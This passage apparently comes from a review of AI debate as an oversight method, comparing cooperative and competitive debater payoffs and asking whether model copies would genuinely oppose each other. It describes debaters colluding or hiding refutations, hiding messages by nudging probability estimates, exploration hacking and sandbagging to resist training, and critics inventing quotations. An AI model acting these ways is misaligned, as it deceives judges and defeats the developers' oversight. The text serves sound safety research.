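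Bob's prescribed job in the random-checking protocol is to solve a small optimisation problem and draw a random number. A trusted program could do both, and the protocol's guarantee would then no longer depend on Bob or his motivation. Bob could no longer help Alice by steering the debate toward her true subclaims. An opposed critic would still be useful, because one who already knows where the flaw is can expose it in one debate instead of thousands.

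Two other recent proposals remove the opponent. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able models with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. They show that a single untrusted model can convince a judge as long as the final answer would stay the same if a small fraction of the human answers were wrong. The judge can then spot-check those answers.

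In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026), the person or laboratory that answers each question digitally signs the answer, and the model then proves that the signed answers support its conclusion. This works even for fragile arguments, but the judge has to trust whoever signs. Someone also has to specify the whole computation beforehand, as in *How to Avoid Debate*, whereas a debater can break down a claim during the debate.

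## The case for debaters that cooperate

Most attempts to repair debate change the rules but keep the debaters' payoffs opposed. Chen and colleagues blame the opposed payoffs and would reward both debaters for informing the judge. Lechner and colleagues add that debaters have to learn during training what the judge accepts, and that partners may learn this faster than opponents.

### What each design rewards

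Suppose a language model has written a math problem to a list of requirements, and the judge wants to know whether it broke any of them. Alice says it did, and Bob says it didn't. Chen and colleagues compare three ways to reward them:

- **Competitive.** Each debater's payoff is the probability that the judge takes its side. This is ordinary debate.
- **Consensus-seeking.** Both debaters gain if they end up agreeing.
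- **Collaborative.** Each debater's payoff is the amount of information its message gives about the true answer, beyond what the judge already had.

In the competitive design, Alice gains by making the judge suspect an error, whether or not there is one, and Bob gains by making the judge less suspicious. If each can argue equally well in either case, the judge hears the same two speeches whatever the truth is, and learns nothing. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Chen and colleagues prove that in the equilibrium worst for the judge, competitive debate leaves the judge's error rate unchanged.

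Consensus-seeking also loses information, because the judge in the model sees only the points that both debaters accept. If Alice drops a correct objection to reach agreement, the judge never hears it. Collaborative debaters instead pass on everything useful they know, including their disagreements. The judge can ignore their messages, so it does no worse than it would alone, and it does better if the messages are informative.

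### What the theory assumes

Chen and colleagues rank collaboration first and competition last, but they score competition by its worst equilibrium and the other two designs by their best. They accept that competitive debate can also have informative equilibria, and that other researchers' experiments seem to have reached some.

In one simple case, no competitive equilibrium helps the judge. Suppose both debaters, Alice and Bob, know the truth, and each can make any speech, true or false, without penalty. The judge reacts only to the speeches, so Alice and Bob play the same game whichever of them is right. In a zero-sum game, a player's chance of winning is the same in every equilibrium. Alice therefore wins as often when she is wrong as when she is right.

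That result is even worse for competition than the one Chen and colleagues prove, but it holds only if the truth makes no difference to what a debater can say convincingly. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that it does, because lies are harder to defend. In their experiment with handwritten digits, for example, the debaters could reveal only real pixels, so the liar could not simply copy the honest debater's evidence.

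The theorem also assumes a judge who draws every possible conclusion from the information it has. That judge wouldn't need the prime-counting debate, because it could work out the count from the question alone. Debate is meant for judges who can't do that. Bob points a limited judge to one number it can test, and the judge then reaches the correct verdict even though both debaters only want to win.

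### A payoff that needs the answer

The collaborative payoff avoids babbling because it rewards information directly. But someone has to measure that information by comparing the debaters' messages with the true answers to many questions. Developers who had those answers would need debate much less. Irving and colleagues rejected direct rewards for honesty because of a similar difficulty.

The payoff doesn't favor honesty either. If Alice says yes whenever the answer is no, and no whenever it is yes, her messages carry as much information as honest ones would, and a judge who knows that she always lies can work out the answer.

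Developers could instead reward both debaters whenever the judge gets the answer right. The developers would still need to know the correct answers, and the debaters could again end up babbling, because neither gains by saying anything useful if the judge ignores them.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, test a payoff that doesn't require knowing the true answers. They score one model's answer by how much it helps a third model, the expert, predict a second model's answer. The score is the log probability the expert gives to the second model's answer after seeing the first model's answer, minus the log probability it gave before.

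Suppose two models' honest answers to yes-or-no questions match 80% of the time, and yes and no are equally common. In base-2 logarithms, a match scores log(0.8/0.5) = 0.68 and a mismatch scores log(0.2/0.5) = −1.32. If both models are honest, each averages about 0.28. A model that reverses its answers while the other stays honest averages −0.92. If both reverse their answers, they match as often as before and again average 0.28.

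The main theorem assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are distributed. Under that assumption, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives the models a higher score. A second theorem relaxes this assumption for large and varied groups of models. But both theorems concern whether a model reports what it believes, so the score doesn't penalise a mistake that all the models share.

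Qiu and colleagues used this payoff to train an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive. The model recovered most of its lost truthfulness, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. So developers can sometimes reward truthfulness without an answer key. But this method scores answers, and a payoff for truthful arguments would have to handle much longer and more varied messages.

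### Finding errors in GPT-4's work

Chen and colleagues tested the three designs on 420 GPT-4 responses, about 62% of which contain errors. In these responses, GPT-4 wrote math problems, checked claims against evidence, or judged whether questions were answerable.

The collaborative debaters still had opposite answers to defend, and they debated only when their first answers differed. They were prompted to quote evidence, test both positions, acknowledge the opponent's strongest correct point and name a possible weakness in their own argument.

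The table shows average F2 scores out of 100. F2 combines precision, *P*, the share of flagged responses that contain errors, with recall, *R*, the share of errors that the judge flags. Its formula, 5*PR*/(4*P* + *R*), gives more weight to recall. The first model in each pair also acted as judge.

| Debaters | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
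| GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 82.2 | 56.4 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini | 82.2 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small | 82.2 | 34.0 | 75.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 81.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 57.0 | 81.6 | 84.7 |

Chen and colleagues say in a summary that competition scored 14 to 45 points lower than the better model alone on four of the six pairs, but the scores for individual pairs show larger losses, of 18 to 57 points on five pairs and 2 points on the sixth. Competitive debaters misstated the requirements and made overconfident claims, and the judge flagged far fewer of the real errors, which is a serious failure for an oversight method.

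Collaboration beat competition for every pair of models, but its advantage over a single model was much smaller. It scored 0.5 to 4.1 points higher than a single model for four pairs and up to 3 points lower for the other two. In ten repeated runs, it gained an average of 2.6 and 2.1 points for the two pairs of similarly capable models.

Even these gains are hard to interpret, because a judge can score well on F2 by flagging almost everything. With this share of errors, a program that called every response wrong would score 89.2, higher than any result in the table. Some of the differences between designs may reflect how readily the judge flags an error rather than how well it recognises one.

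The judge also affected how badly competition did. The first two rows have the same two debaters, but competition lost 26 points with GPT-4o mini as the judge and only 2 with Llama. Competition was also handicapped because its debaters argued about every response, even when they had agreed at first. When Chen and colleagues reran it with debates only where the first answers differed, its score rose but stayed below collaboration's on every pair.

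Collaboration seems to help mainly by combining models that know different things. When GPT-4o mini debated a copy of itself, it scored 80.9 in the collaborative design and 61.2 in the competitive one, both below the 82.2 it scored alone. This limits how far the results apply to the form of debate Irving and colleagues proposed, in which a model learns by debating itself.

Another limitation is that Chen and colleagues prompted their debaters instead of training them, so the payoffs in the theory appear in the experiment only as instructions. Instructions can lose their effect once training starts. Kenton and colleagues told their critic to act as an honest broker, but it still learned to attack because attacking earned more reward. Chen and colleagues suggest training debaters with a reward for information, but developers would then need the true answers again.

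### Letting the debaters change their minds

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used judges much weaker than the debaters, which is closer to the situation debate is meant for. Two models start with different answers and look for the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on. After each turn, each model either keeps its answer or adopts the other's.

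Jiang and colleagues used 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of the two models was right at first. Judges averaged 62.1% accuracy with the collaborative method, compared with 49.2% after debates in which neither model could change its answer. The collaborative method did better in 10 of 12 comparisons.

A coin toss between the two answers would have been right half the time, so fixed-position debate did not usefully help these judges choose. But the collaborative method was not clearly better than trusting the more accurate model in each pair, which was right 64.6% of the time on average before any discussion.

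The judge also rarely had a disagreement to settle, because the models agreed in at least 96% of cases. In the runs where Jiang and colleagues counted, GPT-4o mini, as judge, accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Such a judge will almost always accept a wrong answer if the models agree on it, a problem Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. They acknowledge that the method therefore relies on models that reason well and follow instructions. Stronger judges did about three or four points better with ordinary debate.

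### Learning what the judge accepts

A collaborative critic can disagree with the proposer, and in training it may be important that it does. In Lechner and colleagues' first example, a critic (Bob) who echoed the proposer (Alice) left at least a quarter of all answers wrong on average. Lechner and colleagues therefore proposed scoring each debater by regret, which counts only the debates that debater lost but could have won. The number of wrong answers can't exceed the two debaters' combined regret, because every wrong answer adds to someone's regret. If the judge rejects a wrong answer, Alice could have won with the right answer and a good argument. If the judge accepts it, Bob missed a refutation, since a wrong answer always has one.

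In the example, if Bob always contradicts Alice, he has no regret, and only one of her four combinations of answer and argument survives his attacks. If she tries them in random order, she is equally likely to fail zero, one, two or three times before finding it. The average is 1.5, which is the limit on expected wrong answers.

A second example shows that opponents can do badly even if both minimise their worst-case regret. In each round, the debaters get either a new routine question or one special question that can come up repeatedly.

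Alice knows that the answer to every routine question is no. But she has two possible arguments, and if she picks the wrong one, Bob can make the judge say yes. The right argument varies unpredictably from question to question, so in the worst case she loses half of these debates despite always giving the correct answer. On the special question, the judge gives the true answer whatever the debaters say.

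Cooperating debaters guess the answer to the special question once, remember the verdict and make at most one mistake. An opposed Alice could do the same, but her strategy would still be optimal by the standard of worst-case regret if she guessed again every time. She would lose half of the debates about the special question, which is no worse than her unavoidable worst case on the routine ones. If the special question came up in every round, she would give the wrong answer half the time.

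So minimising worst-case regret doesn't guarantee that opponents will learn well. But opposition doesn't necessarily stop them from learning, because an Alice who opposes the other debater and remembers the verdict also minimises worst-case regret. Ordinary training would probably teach her to repeat an answer that had just won.

Lechner and colleagues also assume that the cooperators want to give as few wrong answers as possible, and treat the two as a single learner. Developers couldn't reward them for avoiding wrong answers, because under the rules of the game developers see only the verdicts and never learn which answers were wrong. Suppose they rewarded both debaters whenever the judge accepted Alice's answer. In the first example, Alice could then give a wrong answer with the bad argument, Bob could repeat it, and both would get the full reward in every round.

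Partners who did want the right answer could instead try the same argument twice, with Bob replying yes once and no once. If the verdict stayed the same, the argument would be the good one and the verdict would be the true answer. If the verdict changed, they would know to use the other argument. Bob would contradict Alice in one of the two rounds because that would be the quickest way to learn which argument was good.

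Cooperation doesn't protect against an unreliable judge, either. In another of Lechner and colleagues' examples, the true answer is always the same, and a randomly chosen pair of arguments leads the judge to it three times in four. Cooperating debaters that follow the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. But if the judge gives the wrong answer in a random third of rounds whatever the arguments, its verdicts are right only half the time (2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2). The debaters then learn nothing from the verdicts, and half of their answers are wrong.

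### Paying for improvement

In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two models to cooperate. One answers users' requests. The other gives feedback when an answer is unsafe or refuses a harmless request, and the first model then revises the answer. An answer scores 1 if it has neither fault and 0 otherwise. The feedback model's main reward is the revised answer's score minus the original's.

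The feedback model therefore gains a point for fixing a bad answer, loses a point for spoiling a good one, and gets nothing from this part of its reward for leaving a good answer alone. Unlike the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained, it has no reason to nitpick. It gets this reward only if it judged the original answer correctly. When Zhang and colleagues removed that condition, the model became less accurate at telling good answers from bad.

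On one set of adversarial prompts, the share of unsafe answers fell from 39.0% to 4.6%. On a set of harmless but sensitive requests, refusals fell from 45.3% to 9.9%. Training the answering model alone on the same score reduced these figures to 13.2% and 11.9%, so the second model helped mostly with safety.

The scores come from another language model, which labels each answer as unsafe, a needless refusal, or neither. The method therefore depends on that model recognising a bad answer without help. Suppose an answer has a dangerous flaw that the labelling model misses. The answer scores 1 both before the feedback and after the flaw is gone, so the feedback model gets no reward for finding it. A critic in a debate could win by explaining the flaw to the judge.

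### When to use each design

Cooperation is the better choice when developers have good reason to trust the models' goals or can score the final output reliably. It is most useful when the models know different things. For models of similar ability, consensus-seeking is an alternative that uses less text. In Chen and colleagues' tests with Llama and GPT-4o mini, it did almost as well as the collaborative design with half to three quarters as much text. When one model was much weaker, consensus-seeking usually did worse than the stronger model alone.

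Opposition works better than cooperation when developers can't assume the models are aiming for the right answer, provided the judge can check the critic's claims. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested this on code and logic problems. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge verified the critic's claims, but it had no effect when the critic was no better than the judge. One independent critique gave most of the benefit, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

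Rebuttals may matter more in training. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Bob then learned to invent quotations and falsely claim that Alice had misread the question, and these tactics easily swayed the judge. Letting Alice reply helped more with this judge than with the stronger one.

Developers could also combine the two designs. Cooperating models could prepare an answer, and a separate critic with no share in their reward could then earn its own reward for arguing against it.

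## Whether a model will oppose a copy of itself

In Irving and colleagues' proposal, Alice and Bob can be the same model, which defends the answer under one prompt and attacks it under another. Developers can give the two roles opposite rewards, but the copies may still share goals unrelated to who wins the debate. They also know the same things, so it isn't obvious what Bob can tell the judge that Alice couldn't.

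### The 2018 case for copies

Irving and colleagues wanted debaters of equal strength, which copies provide automatically. But equally strong debaters can still have unequal chances of winning, because one has to speak first. In the hardest version of the handwritten-digit game, both sides used the same search program, and the honest debater won 51.0% of the time when moving first and 68.4% when moving second. Irving and colleagues suggest having the debaters speak simultaneously, holding two debates with the order reversed, or giving one side a handicap, as in Go, where the second player gets 6.5 extra points.

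Assigning sides can also give one copy an advantage. Both copies believe the same answer, so one has to argue against its own belief. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that this makes a debater less convincing, which helps the judge if the shared belief is right and hurts if it is wrong. The original rules avoid this problem by letting both debaters defend the same answer.

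A debater can also more easily tell what its opponent is thinking if the two are copies. Irving and colleagues propose giving each debater the other's activations from earlier turns, which are the values the network computed while producing its statements. Bob would receive these as fixed inputs, so that training would not teach Alice to adjust her activations to disrupt his arguments. They expected this to make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". Bob would know that Alice was lying, but he would still have to convince a judge who sees only the words. Shared activations would help less with an obfuscated argument, because Alice doesn't know where the error is either.

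In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, each debater reasons privately before making its statement. Neither the judge nor the other debater sees this reasoning, so Bob has to find Alice's errors from her written solution alone.

### Opposite scores for one model

Irving and colleagues argued that repeating a zero-sum game gives the debaters no reason to trade favors. This assumes that each debater cares only about its own wins and losses.

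The assumption that each debater tries to maximize only its own reward is less safe when the debaters are copies of the same model. Suppose the model acts to maximize the total reward that all its copies receive. If Alice's reward is *r* and Bob's is 1 − *r*, every debate adds 1 to that total, so letting a lie pass doesn't reduce it, however many debates the copies play.

Training can still make the two roles oppose each other, because it scores them separately. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm picks one turn of a debate, keeps everything before it fixed and samples several alternative replies. Suppose Alice's solution is wrong and the model writes four critiques as Bob. Two expose the error and get a reward of 0.75 each, and two miss it and get 0.25 each. Reinforcement learning then makes critiques that expose the error more likely. Alice's reward isn't part of this comparison, so training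 can produce a critic that attacks even though attacking doesn't raise the model's total reward across both roles.

Training on sampled critiques works only if at least one of them exposes the error. This training shapes how the model behaves as Bob but doesn't determine its goals. The resulting model could have winning as Bob as a goal, or it could attack for some other reason and stop if an attack conflicted with a more important goal.

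### Winning and doing something else as well

Even a model that wants to win can usually choose among winning arguments. In an example from Holland and colleagues, the question is whether a bridge is unsafe, and Alice correctly argues that it is. She also wants the judge to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage, so she picks accurate evidence that points that way, and she wins.

Holland and colleagues write such a debater's payoff as

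*U* = Φ + *λ*Ψ,

where Φ is 1 if the debater wins and 0 if not, Ψ measures success at the second aim, and *λ* is the weight the debater gives it. They ask how much Ψ a debater can achieve while keeping its chance of winning above a chosen level. The weight can be tiny. If two arguments are equally likely to win, any *λ* above zero is enough to decide between them.

Ψ measures one particular second aim, giving the judge information about a yes-or-no question that nobody is debating. It is the number of bits the judge's view of the debate reveals about that question. Suppose a program searches a list that contains eight valid entries, six of them in one half, which is equally likely to be the left or the right. The program tries entries at random and returns the first valid one it finds. Its answer is always correct, but it comes from the fuller half three times in four, so someone who sees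 the answer can guess which half is fuller with 75% confidence, a gain of about 0.19 bits. A program can send a message of its own in the same way by deliberately searching one half more often than the other.

Holland and colleagues apply this to doubly-efficient debate, in which Alice states a probability at each step and a random draw decides how the argument continues. She raises every probability by a small amount Δ to send "yes" and lowers it to send "no". If the final answer is no more sensitive than the individual judgments behind it, she can use any Δ below 1/2,400. Her chance of winning then stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what the claim would justify.

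The amount she reveals grows with Δ²*T*, where *T* is the number of steps, until the judge's view contains the whole message. The square appears because her nudges must be distinguishable from chance. Over *T* steps, they shift the expected number of "yes" draws by Δ*T*, while random variation is on the order of √*T*. The shift becomes noticeable when Δ√*T* is around 1. At the largest safe Δ, that takes about six million steps, ignoring a constant the theorem does not specify.

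So a short debate under these rules would leak almost no information. A debater that writes ordinary sentences could probably leak far more, since it can choose what to mention, what to leave out and what to put first, but Holland and colleagues don't measure this.

### Checking for drift

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge a series of estimates as well as a single one. He can claim that Alice's probabilities have been too high or too low on average over the last *W* steps, and the judge then compares those probabilities with human answers. Averaging over more steps cancels more of the random error, so the smallest bias Bob can expose shrinks with √*W*. With a window of 256 steps, he can catch a bias of 1/2,400. An honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one who shifts her estimates by that much wins less than 1% of the time.

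To catch a bias half as large, the judge has to check a window four times as long. The check also detects only drift in one direction. If Alice raised her odd-numbered estimates and lowered her even-numbered ones, the average would be about zero, and anyone who knew the pattern could still read the message.

Holland and colleagues give only Alice the second aim. If Bob is a copy of her, he may well share it, since both would have any unintended aim the model acquired in training. The paper doesn't analyse this case, but its payoffs imply that without the drift check, Bob would gain nothing by exposing her, so he would stay silent if he gave the shared aim any weight. With the check, a successful challenge wins him a debate that he would otherwise lose about two times in three, so he would stay silent only if the message were worth more to him than about two thirds of a win. The check therefore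 helps somewhat even when the debaters are copies, as long as they care much more about winning than about the aim they share.

*Unexploitable search*, a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, describes a similar danger in open-ended work. A model that advises on which experiments to run could give sound advice every time and still never mention certain things the researchers have overlooked. The post proposes a separate zero-sum game to make the model's choices less predictable:

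1. Bob secretly picks a rule that labels some answers as bad.
2. Alice gives an answer. If the rule doesn't flag it, she wins.
3. If the rule does flag it, Bob wins if he can produce a similarly good answer that the rule doesn't flag.

Suppose eight research plans are equally good. If Alice always recommends the same one, Bob can flag it, offer another and win every time. If she picks among all eight at random, she wins at least one time in eight, because he has to leave at least one plan unflagged to offer in place of hers. Her best strategy is therefore to recommend each plan equally often, so she can't steer the research. If every harmful plan has an equally good harmless one close to it, at least half of her recommendations will be harmless.

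Half is a low standard, and a commenter objected that the game could make an otherwise harmless Alice worse, because Bob could flag her harmless plans and push her toward harmful ones. The reply was that most of the rules Bob would use against a harmless Alice are unrelated to safety, and that the aim is mainly to stop her from pursuing the same hidden goal across many answers.

The post also warns that Alice and Bob might collude if they share misaligned goals. For example, Bob could flag only those of the eight plans that Alice never recommends. A second zero-sum game does not solve this problem if the same two copies play it.

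If Anyone Builds It's *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* goes further and says that AIs smart enough to matter would likely collude. It compares them to a city of sociopaths ruled by a few children, who pay informers from a treasure chest. The arrangement fails once the sociopaths can take the chest. The comparison fits debaters that can seize their rewards. It applies less to models that can't, because whether they collude still depends partly on how much they value their shared aim compared with a win.

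### Refutations that training never tries

Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, examine what developers would have to prove before relying on debate. They sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system is a research agent trained by playing both sides of debates. The argument has four main claims:

- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
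- An agent that plays well gives correct answers most of the time.
- Continued training keeps its error rate low while it is in use.
- The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

In debate, playing well means playing close to an equilibrium. Training normally pushes a model toward an equilibrium by rewarding better moves, but it can only reward moves that the model tries. In exploration hacking, a model deliberately avoids a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training won't reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues give the example of debaters that avoid certain good counterarguments to keep humans from learning about them.

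Suppose the model, as Bob, would use a particular refutation only once in a million debates. In 100,000 training debates, there is a 90% chance that it never uses it. In that case, both debaters' rewards would level off, just as they would if training had succeeded. Alice's false answer would withstand every argument Bob did make, and the developers would wrongly conclude that it had no refutation. The first claim in the safety case would be false, and the second would not apply, because it concerns only agents that play well.

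The sketch therefore requires exploration guarantees, Buhl and colleagues' term for evidence that the model isn't passing up substantial rewards. This would address collusion over verdicts without anyone having to determine the model's intentions. If Bob hides a flaw he knows about, his silence shows up as missed reward, because he could have earned more by exposing it.

Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to look for reward that Bob has missed. Developers could sample many replies from a weaker model they trust and see whether any does better than Bob's. They could also freeze Alice and train Bob further against her. A large drop in her reward would suggest that earlier training had missed strong attacks. But the trusted model may be too weak to find the refutation, and Bob may go on avoiding it during the extra training. Other ideas involve studying the network's internals. Buhl and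 colleagues say they don't know how to get robust guarantees and call this a major gap in their argument.

There is some evidence that the danger is real. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform selectively. The models could then resist later reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks while still doing well on related ones. Because the researchers taught the models to do this, the experiment shows that exploration hacking can work, but not how often models would start it on their own.

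Exploration guarantees also wouldn't catch a second aim that a model can pursue without losing reward. Alice loses no reward by choosing evidence that blames the bridge's maintenance, and Bob loses none by letting it pass. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that true but subtly misleading claims might get through debates about whether a research paper is accurate, and cite unexploitable search as work on such errors.

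Copies may be able to collude without communicating. The safety case has the research agent work in an isolated data centre that developers reset after every task, so that sabotage can't build up from one task to the next. Buhl and colleagues note that copies might coordinate anyway because they come from the same underlying system. Each copy could reason that the others will decide as it does, and act on a common plan. Such a plan could not benefit both sides in a purely zero-sum debate, but it becomes a threat when the copies share a goal beyond the verdict.

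This matters for the safety case's final check, which accepts a paper only if it passes several separate debates. If each of ten debates had an independent 50% chance of exposing a false paper, the paper would pass all ten about once in a thousand times. But if every copy of Bob avoids the same refutation, ten debates are no more likely to expose the paper than one.

### What a second copy knows

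Young (2026) argues in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* that debate between copies has no advantage over reinforcement learning from AI feedback, even if the copies oppose each other and try every attack they can think of. In that simpler method, a single model learns from an AI's assessments of how well its answers follow written principles.

Young represents each possible output as a vector, or arrow. The outputs available to a model fill a subspace, such as a flat plane within three-dimensional space. Another arrow, *w*, has length 1 and points in the direction that scores highest under the principles. The best score a model can reach alone is the length of the shadow that *w* casts on the model's subspace. Two debaters can reach everything in their combined subspace, so their best score is the length of the shadow that *w* casts on the combined subspace.

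The difference between the models shows up in the principal angles between their subspaces. These are all zero if the subspaces are the same and all 90 degrees if the subspaces have nothing in common. Let *K* be the better model's score alone. Let *η* be the length of the part of *w* that only the other model's subspace can add. The two parts are at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem the debate score is √(*K*² + *η*²), and the advantage of debate is

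Δ = √(*K*² + *η*²) − *K*.

This Δ is unrelated to the Δ in Holland and colleagues' model. Suppose the task is to write a contract for a clinical trial, which depends equally on law and medicine. One model knows only the law and the other only the medicine. Each scores 0.71 alone, and together they score 1, so debate adds 0.29.

When the models know nearly the same things, debate's advantage almost disappears. If the better model scores 0.6 alone and *η* is 0.06, debate adds only 0.003 to that score. If *η* is ten times larger, debate adds 0.25. If the debaters are copies, their subspaces are identical, so *η* is zero and debate adds nothing. Young concludes that shared weights, which Irving and colleagues had presented as a convenient way to match the debaters, eliminate debate's advantage.

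Young states the same result for models trained on identical data, assuming that identical data gives them identical subspaces. But training involves randomness, which Young lists elsewhere as a source of differences between models, so the result is exact for copies and only approximate for models trained separately on the same data.

### Knowing about a flaw and pointing it out

The theorem leaves out the main reason for using debate. Young assumes a judge who always scores outputs correctly, and a single model trained by such a judge will learn to give the best answer it can. Irving and colleagues proposed debate for judges who miss flaws. Alice may know that her answer is wrong and say nothing, since the judge will reward it anyway. Bob, her copy, knows it too, but he is rewarded for saying so, and the judge then learns what both models already knew.

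Experiments support this view. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reviews earlier work in which both debaters had read the same text, which the judge couldn't see. Debate helped the judge more than consultancy did, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. This benefit didn't come from pooling different knowledge, since the debaters had the same information. The comparison somewhat overstates debate's advantage, because the adviser often had to argue for a wrong answer, whereas a single model trained on feedback may choose which answer to defend.

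Kenton and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing debate between copies with a single model trained on feedback from the same weak judge. Debate's peak accuracy was about two percentage points higher. The single model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and a critic made this harder. Young accepts that real judges make mistakes but expects both methods to reach the same result when the debaters share all their knowledge. That would be reasonable if the mistakes were random, which they were not in this experiment.

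Two copies of a model can also have different information at a given moment. Alice solves the problem, and Bob starts from her finished solution and looks for errors. He may find one that she would have found only by checking her own work. A single model could also check its own solution if its training rewarded it for doing so.

So the theorem is best read as a result about combining knowledge. It gives a good reason not to expect two copies of a model to solve problems together that neither could solve alone, but it doesn't show that a copy is useless as a critic.

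### Pairing different models

Young's analysis favors debaters with different knowledge, but competition can stop them from combining it. Suppose each debater can either contribute what it knows to a joint answer or argue only for its own position. The answer scores 1 if both contribute, 0.6 if neither does and 0.2 if only one does. Each debater receives the answer's score, plus a bonus of 0.5 if it argues for its own position. Alice moves first. If she contributes, Bob does too, because he gets 1 instead of 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, and Alice also gets 1. If she argues for her own position, Bob argues for his, and each gets 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Alice therefore doesn't contribute, and the answer scores only 0.6. If the bonus were below 0.4, both would contribute.

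These numbers are only illustrative, but Young proves that such a threshold exists in general. Young also suggests that weaker competition, or cooperation of the kind Chen and colleagues propose, may work better for combining knowledge. The debaters in this model share the answer's score, so the game isn't zero-sum and doesn't show what fully opposed debaters would do.

Using different models could make oversight more reliable in other ways. Young cites work by Goel and colleagues (2025), who found that the errors of leading models become more alike as the models improve, and that model diversity improves AI oversight. Different models are also probably less likely than copies to share an accidental aim, or to predict each other well enough to coordinate without communicating.

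But developers who pair different models lose some of the benefits that Irving and colleagues wanted from using copies. One debater may be much stronger than the other, and neither can easily read the other's activations. The debaters may also disagree about their chances of winning, which allows a kind of deal that Kovařík ruled out by assuming the debaters were copies in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*.

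A compromise would be to train copies of one model on different specialities, such as law and medicine. Young considers this the most natural setting for debate between models with different knowledge. The debaters would remain similar in general ability, but both could retain any hidden aim that the original model had.

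## Whether debaters keep disagreeing over many turns

The theory behind debate requires Bob to attack at every turn. Without assigned sides, language models that read one another's answers often come to agree, and some abandon correct answers in the process. Models told to take opposite sides remain confident that they will win over three rounds, but over twenty turns with nothing at stake they mostly move towards agreement. Researchers got these results by prompting models rather than rewarding them for winning, so the results only show how models behave before debate training.

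### When agreement is harmless

The 2018 rules let both debaters defend the same answer and let either resign. Suppose each debater wins half the time when their answers match. Bob then gains by contradicting Alice only if he expects to beat her more than half the time. If he agrees with her, the judge learns that he saw no objection likely to win. The judge learns much less if the rules reward Bob for agreeing, as consensus-seeking designs do.

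For example, suppose Alice is right half the time, and Bob challenges 90% of her wrong answers and 10% of her right ones. When he doesn't challenge her, she is right 90% of the time. If he never challenges any answer, the judge learns nothing from his silence, and the chance that she is right stays at 50%.

In Irving and colleagues' cat-or-dog game, a debater's failure to challenge a claim about a pixel is almost conclusive evidence that the claim is true. Each debater may reveal one pixel of the hidden photograph during the whole debate. If Alice lies about the color of a pixel, Bob can win at once by revealing that pixel, so if he doesn't, he is admitting that she told the truth.

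Agreement can also narrow a dispute to something the judge can check. In another of their examples, both debaters accept that a mathematical object is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. Alice denies only that the object is unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that she is wrong. But the judge can rely on the agreed premises only if one of the debaters would have gained by disputing a false one.

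Silence about one argument among several is weaker evidence of agreement. Competitive debaters lose credit for leaving an argument unanswered, but under the 2018 proposal a debater only needs to expose a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments. If Bob attacks Alice's third argument, he has not necessarily accepted the first two.

The debaters may also agree that a question is too hard. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward an admission of ignorance only if the debater can defend it. For example, Alice might say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare, and Bob could beat her by naming an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. Developers would notice if debaters claimed ignorance all the time, but they might miss a case where Alice should have admitted ignorance and Bob couldn't win by pointing that out.

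Even when the debaters' payoffs are opposed, Bob's agreement is evidence of what the judge would accept, and only indirectly of what is true. If no argument will change the judge's belief in a false answer, both debaters do best by giving that answer.

### Copies that read one another's answers

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave the same problem to ten copies of a small language model. In the second and third rounds, each copy saw the other nine copies' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning, and could revise its own answer. The group's answer was the most common one. For comparison, copies also revised their answers without seeing the others'. The problems were arithmetic questions with unusually large numbers and multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics, logic and accounting.

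This is multi-agent debate, with no sides, judge or opposed rewards. All figures in the table are percentages. "Agreement" is the share of copies that gave the most common answer. The last column shows how often a copy abandoned a correct answer after reading the others' answers.

| Model and task | Team accuracy, shared answers | Team accuracy, revising alone | Agreement, shared answers | Agreement, revising alone | Correct answers abandoned |
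|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 58.8 | 61.0 | 83.5 | 73.0 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 39.3 | 41.0 | 67.6 | 46.5 | 10.9 |
| Ministral-3-8B, arithmetic | 20.7 | 48.3 | 42.3 | 55.2 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 60.7 | 66.7 | 90.1 | 81.7 | 12.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 45.0 | 47.7 | 79.6 | 64.0 | 21.4 |
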